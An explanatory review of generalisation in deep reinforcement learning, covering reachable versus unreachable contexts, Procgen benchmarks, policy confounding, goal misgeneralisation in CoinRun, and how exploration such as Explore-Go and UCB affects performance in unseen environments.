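# Explore-Go and exploration strategies for generalisation in deep reinforcement learning

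## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise to unseen states?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulation, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, which lets the agent work from camera images and other inputs too varied to list in a table.

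Agents trained this way have mastered Atari games and StarCraft II, controlled the plasma in a fusion reactor and steered stratospheric balloons, but they are brittle. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed that agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed badly on the eleventh. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) still describes agents as typically unable to cope with settings even slightly different from those they trained in.

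One response is Explore-Go, a method from Delft University of Technology that starts each training episode with a period of exploration that ignores the task, so that the agent practises from many more starting points. Test situations can be new in several ways, and a method that helps with one kind of novelty may not help with another.

### The basic terms

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. An episode is one run from a starting state until the agent finishes, fails or runs out of time. The agent's policy is a rule that maps each state to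 an action, or to a probability for each action.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Discounting favours quick solutions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

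An agent rarely knows these values, so it has to estimate them. Deep Q-Network (DQN), a widely used algorithm, trains a neural network to predict Q-values and then picks the action with the highest one. After each step from state s to a next state s′, DQN moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ × (the highest estimated Q-value in s′)

The reward r comes from the environment, but the second term is the network's own estimate. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it lets errors spread. Suppose the best action in s′ has a true value of 0.9, but the network's estimate is 0.5. With no reward on this step and γ = 0.99, the target is 0.495 instead of 0.891, and training pulls the estimate for s towards the wrong value.

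DQN stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. Older versions of the policy collected much of this data, so DQN is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from data that its current policy didn't collect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the other algorithm common in this literature, is on-policy. It adjusts the policy directly, in deliberately small steps, using data that the current policy has just collected.

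Both kinds of agent need to explore, because an agent that always repeats its best-known action never finds a better one. The simplest scheme is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise follows its policy. With three actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the preferred action about 93% of the time. More directed schemes add an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent gives itself for visiting novel or uncertain states. A common bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state, so the bonus is 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. The count may run over the whole of training or restart in each episode. A coefficient β sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task's reward. In pure exploration, the agent ignores the task's reward and acts only to see new states.

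### One environment, many contexts

An ordinary MDP describes a single environment, but studying generalisation requires a family of environments. The usual model is the contextual MDP, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015. Each state consists of an underlying state and a context. The environment draws the context at the start of an episode and holds it fixed until the end. The context may affect the rewards, the transitions, what the agent observes or where it begins. Biedenkapp gives gravity, the length of a robot's limbs, the weight of a payload and the placement of walls as examples. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), whose terminology much of the later work follows, adds a medical example in which each patient is a context. Patients respond differently to the same treatment, so treating a new patient means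 generalising to a new context.

Four Rooms is a small grid world from the Minigrid collection of test environments. Walls divide a square grid into four rooms, joined by doorways one cell wide. The agent starts in one room and must reach a goal cell, which may be in another. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) test Explore-Go on a modified version in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. In this version, the agent sees an image of the whole grid and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and each episode ends after at most 100 steps. The context is the agent's starting cell and direction, the goal's location and the doorways' positions. The agent trains on 200 contexts and is then tested on 200 others.

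In the zero-shot setting, the agent may interact only with a set of training contexts, C_train, and its score is its expected return on a set of test contexts, C_test, with no further learning allowed. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues assume that the two sets come from the same distribution and share no contexts (C_train ∩ C_test = ∅). Kirk and colleagues also allow test contexts from other distributions. They defend the ban on further learning by arguing that deep reinforcement learning is often too slow or too unsafe to continue in the real world, and that a policy that never changes needs auditing only once.

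None of this guarantees that generalisation is possible. Biedenkapp gives a counterexample with a binary context and a binary action, where the reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An agent that cannot see the context cannot learn which action is right, however long it trains. Kirk and colleagues conclude from such cases that "improving generalisation" means little until one states what the training and test contexts have in common.

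The agent does not face that obstacle in Four Rooms, because the image shows the doorways and the goal. If every observation reveals whatever affects rewards and transitions, and the context never changes during an episode, then the first observation already reveals all of it. One can therefore treat the observations as the states of one large MDP that covers every layout, in which the context only determines the starting state. Generalising to a new context then means generalising to a new starting state, a simplification that much of the later argument relies on. The task is no easier, because a starting state in a new layout still comes with new walls, routes and rewards.

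### Reachable and unreachable states

When contexts are starting states, we can ask whether the agent could have reached a given state during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) first defined this reachability, and the 2026 paper uses the same definition. Let S be the set of all states. A state s belongs to the reachable set Sᵣ if some sequence of actions, starting from at least one training starting state, has a non-zero probability of ending in s. The remaining states form the unreachable set Sᵤ = S \ Sᵣ. Where states are continuous, as with the joint angles of a robot arm, s counts as reachable if some sequence of actions gets arbitrarily close to it.

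A context is reachable if its starting state is reachable. The zero-shot problem then has two pure cases:

- In reachable generalisation, every test episode starts inside the reachable set (S_test ⊆ Sᵣ, where S_test is the set of test starting states).
- In unreachable generalisation, no test episode does (S_test ∩ Sᵣ = ∅).

In Four Rooms, the agent's three actions let it walk to another cell and turn around, but not move a doorway or the goal. A test context is therefore reachable exactly when some training context has the same doorways and goal location, even if the agent's starting position or direction differs. To build the unreachable test set, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues took 200 doorway arrangements that don't appear in training and gave each a new goal, starting cell and direction.

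The states an agent could reach in training may far outnumber those it does reach. An agent that has learned the shortest path from its starting cell to the goal may have spent very little time in the rest of the grid, yet all those cells remain reachable. Coverage is the share of reachable states on which the agent trains. In ordinary single-environment learning, low coverage does no harm, because once the agent acts optimally along its own path, it collects the best possible return and training elsewhere can't improve it.

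That reasoning fails when the test starts the agent somewhere else. Every action from a reachable state leads to another reachable state, so a test episode that starts in a reachable state never leaves the reachable set. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is therefore also optimal in every reachable test context. However, an agent could score perfectly in these contexts by memorising the best action for each reachable state in a lookup table, without having learned anything general. Weltevrede and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that "generalisation" may not be the best word for this case.

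Weltevrede and colleagues assume that an episode starting in an unreachable state never enters a reachable one, which holds in Four Rooms because the doorways do not move during an episode. In an unreachable context, the agent therefore meets only states it could not have found by exploring during training. Even full coverage of the reachable states does not guarantee that the agent will generalise to these contexts, and it is not obvious that coverage should help at all. Explore-Go's main results concern unreachable contexts.

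### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Unfamiliar tests fall into three kinds, depending on what has changed between training and test, but writers on generalisation often call all three out-of-distribution.

The mildest change, and the kind used in Explore-Go's tests, is a new context from the same distribution. For example, a generator produces random Four Rooms layouts, and the agent trains on 200 of them and is tested on others. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, states that such test contexts are not, strictly speaking, out-of-distribution, even when they are unreachable.

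An in-distribution test can still be hard. Two hundred layouts are a small sample of all the ways to place four doorways, a goal and an agent, and a network can fit that sample without learning the underlying rule. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that training on a small number of contexts, even ones drawn from the test distribution, typically yields an overfitted policy whose training return far exceeds its return in unseen contexts.

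A second, harder case is when the test contexts come from a different distribution than the training contexts. The standard example is training a robot's policy in a simulator and then running it on a physical robot. No simulator setting exactly reproduces real friction, lighting and motor delays, so the real world is not a sample from the training distribution. Engineers often respond with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings as widely as possible, hoping that the range will cover real conditions. An agent that succeeds on new contexts from the training distribution may still fail when the distribution shifts, so careful experiments measure the two separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for instance, trains on 20 contexts and reports separate scores for those, for 20 others within the training range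 and for 20 outside it.

In the remaining case, the environment is familiar but the agent's position in it is not. For example, an agent might learn to cross a particular Four Rooms layout by one route, then be placed in a corner that the route never touches. The doorways and goal are the same as in training, but the agent may act badly because it has rarely or never practised from that corner. Such states are called out-of-trajectory. One cause of failure in them is policy confounding, in which the agent's own habits create misleading patterns in its data. The corner in this example is reachable, but Weltevrede and colleagues caution that it is unclear how out-of-trajectory states map onto their division in general.

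### Procgen, and why training scores mislead

For years, researchers hardly measured generalisation. On the most common benchmarks, they trained and tested agents on the same environment, so they could not tell whether an agent had learned to play or had memorised a sequence of moves. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by building Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level from a numerical seed. The seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. All the games use the same 15 actions and show the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

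The usual protocol trains an agent on a fixed set of levels and tests it on the full distribution. The easy setting, which most researchers with modest budgets choose, uses 200 training levels and 25 million steps, while the hard setting uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. Each game is a contextual MDP, and each seed is a context. The full distribution includes the training levels, but they are a tiny share of it. An agent cannot get from one level's layout to another's by playing, so almost every test level is unreachable in the sense defined above.

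How well an agent generalises depends heavily on the number of training levels. In CoinRun, a platform game that later became the first of the Procgen games, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. Across Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that closing the gap between training and test scores could take as many as 10,000. The customary 200 levels are therefore a deliberately hard test, because agents trained on so few levels overfit.

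Another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues shows how misleading a training score can be. They trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as Atari games present them. Finishing one level led to the next, and failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their scores rose. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, the scores collapsed, because the agents had learned almost nothing beyond the opening levels they had played repeatedly.

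The standard measure of this failure is the generalisation gap, the agent's expected return on the training contexts minus its expected return on the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. A random policy does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero, so a small gap may mean good generalisation or no learning at all. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in some Procgen games, where the gap was small only because the agents also did poorly in training. The test return should therefore be the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

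A test score needs a baseline. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares the scores of trained PPO agents with those of uniformly random play on the same levels. The starkest result is in heist, a game in which the agent must collect keys to open locks and receives a reward of 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise.

| Heist, after 25 million steps | Training levels | New levels |
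|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 6.94 | 3.00 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |

The trained agents finished about 69% of the levels they had practised on, roughly double the rate of random play. On new levels they finished about 30%, which is statistically indistinguishable from random play. Judging by the practised levels alone, one would conclude that the agents had largely learned the game. Keshari's training set-up differs from the standard one in a few ways, including the number of parallel environments and the lack of reward normalisation. These differences probably do not explain the result, since the original Procgen agents' test curve for easy heist, as Keshari reads it from the original figure, also ends close to chance.

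Heist is an extreme case. In several other games, agents do far better than chance on new levels, though they still have much room to improve. Procgen researchers often rescale each game's returns so that 0 and 1 roughly mark the lowest and highest scores one could expect. With 200 easy training levels, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports average test scores on this scale of 0.33 for PPO and 0.40 for its own method.

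The test score also depends on how the agent picks its actions at test time. A policy that assigns probabilities to actions can either sample from them or always take the most probable one. In the game miner, Keshari ran the same trained networks both ways after 8 million steps. On new levels, sampling scored 5.93, about five times the 1.17 of random play, while always taking the top action scored 0.60, worse than random. Keshari did not isolate the cause, but a plausible one is that a policy that always takes the top action gets stuck repeating the same failing moves, whereas some randomness would eventually break the loop. Keshari also examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them test on new levels, and nine of those take the sampling rule from a default or from the training loop instead of choosing it explicitly for evaluation.

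## Why do agents that solve their training environments fail outside them?

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. Early on, it tries many actions and visits many states. As its policy improves, it repeats what works, and its data narrow to the few paths the policy takes. Training then corrects the neural network's mistakes only on those paths. The network can therefore rely on any pattern that predicts the right action there, including spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but not in general.

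Neural networks are prone to this failure because, unlike a lookup table, they learn to treat states alike when the differences don't affect their predictions. They may therefore ignore a detail that doesn't matter on the agent's usual path but is essential elsewhere.

### Policy confounding

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, coined the term policy confounding for cases where the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading pattern. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent sees a green or purple signal in the first cell and must walk to the goal of that colour. It receives +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its location but the signal only at the start, so the network also receives past observations.

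At first the agent wanders, so its location is unrelated to the signal, and the network needs both location and signal to predict the final reward. The agent then settles on a short route to each goal, moving up to the upper path after a green signal and down to the lower path after a purple one. From then on, its path matches the signal it saw. Location alone now predicts the right action, so the network can discard the signal after the first step without losing any reward.

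The formal definition compares what the agent sees with what it could have seen. Write Φ(s) for the part of state s that the network uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in the matching states that the policy actually visits. The right side uses the do-operator from causal inference, which stands for setting a quantity by hand instead of observing it. It takes in every state that looks the same under Φ, visited or not. In the maze, let Φ keep only the location. Among visited states, arriving at the green goal always brings +1. If someone places the agent there by hand, the reward may be +1 or −1, because the signal may have been purple.

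Suau and colleagues also prove that if following a policy lets the network predict rewards and transitions from fewer variables than the whole task requires, the policy confounds those variables. Optimal policies are likely to do this because the states they visit tend to contain a lot of redundant information.

To test this in practice, the researchers trained PPO agents in the ordinary maze and regularly tested them in a copy with ice in the middle. The ice makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or vice versa. The agent could have walked the resulting route in the original maze, so nothing about the task is new, and an agent that remembered the signal would still reach the right goal. The return in the icy maze rose with the training return at first, then fell as the agents settled on their routes.

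The researchers also tested directly whether the network used the signal. They gave it the same history twice, with the signal's colour switched in one copy, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the network had learned to use the signal, and switching the colour clearly changed the probabilities in the upper right of the maze. By 100,000 steps it had unlearned this, and the colour mattered only in the first cell.

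The effect can also occur without forgetting. In a second environment, Diversion, the agent always sees its row and column. Its best route stays in the top row, so the network can ignore the row, and the agent fails when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. A third environment, Key2Door, is a corridor in which the agent must pick up a key near the start and then open a door at the far end. An agent that always does this in the same order can treat being near the door as having the key, and it fails when placed there without the key.

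PPO failed in the altered versions of all three environments. DQN, which learns from stored data, did well in both the original and altered versions long after its policy had settled, as long as its replay buffer held 100,000 transitions. When the buffer held only 10,000, DQN's performance in the altered versions also fell. A replay buffer discards its oldest data first, so a small one soon contains little besides transitions from the agent's most recent behaviour.

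Continued exploration helped too. DQN's exploration rate ε normally fell to zero after 20,000 steps, but when the researchers kept it at 0.1, DQN coped with the icy maze even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

These results suggest that the risk is highest when a neural network learns on-policy, late in training, in an environment where past actions largely determine later states. Suau and colleagues describe their remedies as partial, because memory limits the size of a buffer, random actions may be dangerous on real equipment, and enough noise changes which policy is best. They built the three environments to expose the effect and do not establish how often it occurs in realistic tasks.

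### How the training signal can weaken a habit

PPO's failure in these tests has a twist. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, traces much of it to a detail of common PPO implementations. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, make an action more or less likely according to a score. The score can be the Q-value, but most implementations use the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state:

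A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state. With unlimited data, both scores lead to the same average update, and textbooks recommend the advantage because it makes the updates less noisy. With the limited batches of real training, the choice also affects what the network learns to ignore. Suau shows that, for a network that sees only Φ(s), one can rewrite the advantage as

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

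where p is the share of this state and action among all the pairs that look like s to the network, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. The more common a pair becomes, the closer the first factor gets to zero. Rare pairs keep almost their full weight.

Suppose the network in Key2Door receives only the agent's location as input, and the agent is in the last cell before the door. Moving right is correct only if the agent has the key.

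| Score for moving right | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage, random policy | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| Advantage, policy that acts optimally 90% of the time | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every sample with the key pushes the agent towards moving right, while a sample without the key has a score of 0 and no effect. Samples with the key are also far more common: when the agent stands in this cell, it has the key 83.2% of the time even under a random policy, and 99.9% of the time under the 90% policy. With advantages, samples with the key barely change the policy, while the rare samples without it change it strongly. The figures may also explain why random actions did not prevent PPO from failing in Key2Door, since moderate noise still produces almost no visits without the key.

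In the same three environments, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while agents trained on Q-values failed in the altered ones. But the PPO agents in *Bad Habits* failed even though they also used advantages. Suau attributes this to most PPO implementations normalising the advantages in each batch, which rescales them to a standard spread. If nearly all the advantages in a batch are tiny, normalisation enlarges them again and cancels the factor (1 − p). When Suau switched normalisation on in Key2Door, the failure returned. Larger batches partly made up for using Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but did little in the Frozen T-Maze.

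It is uncertain how widely this applies. The derivation assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from actual returns, rather than only from a network with the same blind spot. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes, so broader data may explain some of their success. Suau draws no conclusion about larger tasks and does not guarantee that the network will find the true causes.

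### Taking over from another agent

Agents that control robots also fail off their usual path, and these failures can be severe. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) asked whether a trained agent could take over a simulated robot mid-run from another trained agent. A self-driving system must do something similar when it takes over from a human driver.

They trained 160 agents in the physics simulator MuJoCo, ten for each combination of four walking robots and four algorithms. Each agent made 200 runs, and the researchers took five states from each of its best 100. Other agents then started from those states and had to keep the robot going for a set number of steps. The original agent had successfully continued from each state, so a competent agent should have been able to do the same. Because all the agents learned in the same environment, these states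 are reachable but lie off the test agent's own trajectories.

The table gives the share of attempts that ended in a fall or similar breakdown. Each stranger learned with the same algorithm as the test agent and differed only in the random seed. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) is an off-policy algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied.

| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, strangers' states | SAC, own states | SAC, strangers' states |
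|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The four-legged Ant is hard to knock over, which probably explains its low failure rates. The two-legged Humanoid is the hardest to balance. Lan and colleagues watched the runs and saw that each SAC agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents. An agent that took over from another had to move the robot from that agent's posture to its own without falling. A plot of the states showed almost no overlap between agents, even between two trained by the same algorithm. PPO agents trained to be robust to small disturbances in their observations still failed on 77% of the Humanoid states that came from other such agents.

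Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the network comes to rely on features of its own posture. The relay test cannot confirm this, because a lack of practice in unfamiliar postures would cause the same falls, but the agent's data were too narrow in either case.

Lan and colleagues propose starting some training episodes from different states. They first tried states taken from agents trained beforehand. With one such agent, SAC's failure rate on other SAC agents' Humanoid states rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that single agent. With eight, the failure rate fell to 11.4%. But training eight extra agents takes a lot of computation, so they developed Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which uses states from the agent's own past trajectories.

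During training, the method stores states from which the agent went on to collect high rewards over the next 50 steps. It then starts some short episodes from stored states, each time drawing five candidates and picking the one with the lowest estimated Q-value. When SAC agents were started in Humanoid states taken from other SAC agents, their Q-values averaged 103 where they went on to fail and 305 where they succeeded, compared with about 590 on their own states. A low Q-value for a state that once led to high rewards therefore suggests that the agent can no longer act well from it.

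With this method, the Humanoid failure rate on other SAC agents' states fell to 5.8%, with the same three million training steps and no loss in ordinary performance. When the method picked stored states without using the Q-values, the rate was 19.7%. The agent still failed a quarter of the time on the hardest states, which came from the robustly trained PPO agents, down from 84%. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any stored state, which a physical robot cannot do.

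### Running right instead of seeking the coin

An agent can also fail while remaining competent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite. The agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. At test time, they put it in random accessible places.

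The agents had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, far more than the 200 levels of the usual Procgen test, and they handled new obstacles well. But they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, and the agents had learned the simpler rule. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

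Simple success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This was only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, a margin that avoiding monsters and lava alone could explain.

Langosco and colleagues examined PPO's two parts separately to see what the agent had learned. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates values. Across 950 images, the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, and the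 actor had learned to go right.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

Such small doses don't always work. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that agents still get rewarded for going to the corner when the cheese is near it, whereas a coin in the middle of a level makes it clear that running to the end is wrong.

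### Newer agents and altered games

The same weakness appears in more recent tests across many games and algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed Atari games by editing the console's memory, mostly in ways that should make the games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Space Invaders, the protective shields are shifted by one to three pixels.

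About 130 people practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and a changed version. Their scores rose clearly in 13 of the games. The agents, trained for 200 million frames, did worse in most of the games. Even IMPALA, the deep learning agent that coped best, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. But its score had started so high that its average across a wider set of variations remained above that of expert humans.

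In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent is programmed to move its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. Agents learn to rely on the paddle as a shortcut, and their performance drops when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents that represent the screen as a list of objects were largely unaffected by changes of colour, but most still lost much of their score when the gameplay changed.

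Many recent agents learn a world model, an internal simulator that predicts the results of their actions, and use it to plan. In principle such a model could carry over to new situations. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung et al., 2026) tested two leading examples, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, on six simulated control tasks. The agents trained on clean images and then faced seven kinds of visual change, such as new backgrounds, lighting or camera positions. Out of a possible 1,000, TD-MPC2 averaged 599 and DreamerV3 averaged 635.

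Park and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. An unfamiliar image gives the network a distorted summary of the current state. The world model predicts the next state from that summary and each later state from its own previous prediction, so the distortion can grow at every step of the plan. However, DrQ-v2, a standard agent without a world model, scored 626, so planning did not clearly hurt performance on these tasks. Park and colleagues' method trains TD-MPC2 to make the same predictions from altered images as from nearly clean ones, which raised the average to 778.

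World models can fail even when the rules and the layout stay the same. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two older world-model agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a grid world and measured how well they predicted the next state elsewhere. One test changed only the room's coordinates, shifting them by 26 or 39 cells. Models given the agent's global position made larger errors after the shift, while those given distances to nearby walls stayed much more stable. Some of this difference is expected because the shifted coordinates lay outside the range seen in training. Still, the results show that the choice of inputs alone can determine whether what a model learns in one place applies in another, although the study measured prediction error rather than task performance.

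### Narrow data or missing contexts

These failures differ in whether the missing situations were reachable in training. They were reachable in the Frozen T-Maze, Diversion and Key2Door, where the agent had only to take the other path, use the bottom row or approach the door without the key, respectively. The same is true of the relay failures, since other agents reached the troublesome postures from the same starting conditions. In all these cases, the training contexts contained the necessary experience, but the agent's data included too little of it. More exploration, a larger buffer or more varied starting states can therefore help directly.

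In the coin example, by contrast, more exploration would not have helped, because the standard training levels always placed the coin at the right end. Nor would it have exposed the agent to new camera angles, repainted games or a Pong opponent that stands still, because those contexts were also missing from training. The direct remedy is to add training contexts that break the misleading pattern, as the randomly placed coins did, or to build in an assumption about what should not matter, as Park and colleagues did with altered images.

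Many practical failures probably involve both. An agent trained on 200 Procgen levels has seen few layouts, and has seen each one mainly along its preferred route. Adding levels addresses the first problem, and exploring the existing levels more widely addresses the second. *Bad Habits* and the relay study tested remedies that widened the agent's experience, but only within the same environment or a close variant of it, so they leave open whether wider experience also helps in unreachable contexts.

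## Does exploring the training environments more improve performance in new ones?

In a single environment, an agent needs to explore only until it has found the best policy. After that, trying other actions reduces its reward. Weltevrede and colleagues describe learning to act well in states this policy doesn't visit as wasted effort, which may also use up some of the network's limited capacity. Common exploration schemes likewise reduce exploration during training. Epsilon-greedy agents usually start with mostly random actions and lower ε over time, and a count-based bonus shrinks as the counts grow.

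This reasoning assumes that the agent will always face the same environment. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) points out that with several contexts, a route that is second-best in one may be the best in another. It illustrates this with a simplified version of bigfish, a Procgen game in which the agent controls a fish that must eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. In the training level, one small fish is just above the agent and another is farther away, down and to the right. Random exploration soon finds the closer one, and from then on the agent always swims up. In the test level, a big fish is above the agent, so an agent that keeps swimming up dies. An agent that had also practised the longer route would recognise the situation after one step and turn right. Both agents get the same training score, because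 both eat the closer fish in the training level.

### A five-by-five grid

To show that the effect does not depend on neural networks, Jiang and colleagues built a task small enough for a lookup table. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 5 by 5 grid. In training, it always starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −0.04. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, and everything else stays the same.

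The shortest training route takes four moves and gives a return of 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. The shortest route from the test start takes eight moves and gives a return of 1.72. An agent that never finds the goal runs out of time after 250 steps with a return of −10.

Jiang and colleagues compared two agents that learned by Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, with a table of Q-values instead of a network. One explored with epsilon-greedy. The other used an upper-confidence bonus (UCB), which means that it always took the action with the highest value of

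Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

Here t is the total number of steps so far, N(s, a) counts how often the agent has already tried that action in that state, and c sets the weight of the bonus. The sum is a deliberately optimistic estimate of the action's value, and it is most optimistic for actions the agent has rarely tried.

They tried ten values of ε and ten of c, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each value, and reported each agent's results for the value with the best average test return. Both agents quickly learned the optimal route from the training start. The UCB agent also reliably found the optimal route from the test start, with almost no variation between runs. The epsilon-greedy agent did much worse on average and varied widely, even with its best setting of ε = 0.9. This was the highest value they tried, and it made the agent act at random 90% of the time.

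The kind of exploration therefore mattered as well as the amount. A randomly moving agent starts every episode in the same corner and stops when it reaches the goal, which is in the same row, so it tends to spend less time in the distant rows. The UCB agent favours the actions it has tried least in each cell. Its best setting, c = 45, also gives novelty a very large weight. After 250,000 steps, the most that 1,000 episodes allow, an action the agent has taken 2,000 times still gets a bonus of about 3.5, more than the reward at the goal.

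Theory points the same way. Jiang and colleagues cite a result for tabular Q-learning in which the number of steps needed to bring every Q-value within e of its optimum grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)⁵ e²) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ))

where μ_min is the share of time the agent spends on its least visited state-action pair, and t_mix is the time its behaviour takes to become independent of where it started. Halving μ_min doubles the first term. Because every training episode restarts in the same corner, the Q-values near that corner become accurate first, and the agent can act perfectly there while its values in the opposite corner are still poor. The theorem assumes a fixed exploration policy and one endless run without episodes, so it supports the intuition but doesn't predict the results in the grid.

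Changing the learning algorithm also improved test performance. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy-gradient agent that explored only through the randomness of its own policy, and its test performance fell between that of the two Q-learning agents. Sarsa(λ), an on-policy method that learns Q-values, used plain epsilon-greedy exploration and did better than the policy-gradient agent, though not as well as UCB. Policy gradient and Sarsa(λ) both learn from whole trajectories. When the agent reaches the goal, the reward immediately affects the estimates for all the states along the path, whereas Q-learning passes it back one step at a time. Jiang and colleagues think this explains the improvement, which would mean that test performance depends on how the agent learns from its data as well as on which states it visits.

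A further experiment changed the environment's dynamics instead of the starting cell. The agent trained in still air on a 7 by 7 grid. In the test, a wind blew it two cells off course with a probability of 40%. UCB again did best, but the random wind made returns generally lower and more variable for all methods. This test resembles the relay experiments, where trained agents had to recover from states they would not have reached under their own policies.

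### Does this count as generalisation?

The test start in the 5-by-5 grid is reachable, since the agent could have walked there in training by moving down four times. Weltevrede and colleagues concluded from their definition of reachability that a policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in every reachable test context, including this one. But an agent that acts optimally in only 90% of the reachable states has no such guarantee, and can fail every test if the tests all start in the other 10%. In large environments, where no agent can visit every state, wider coverage makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

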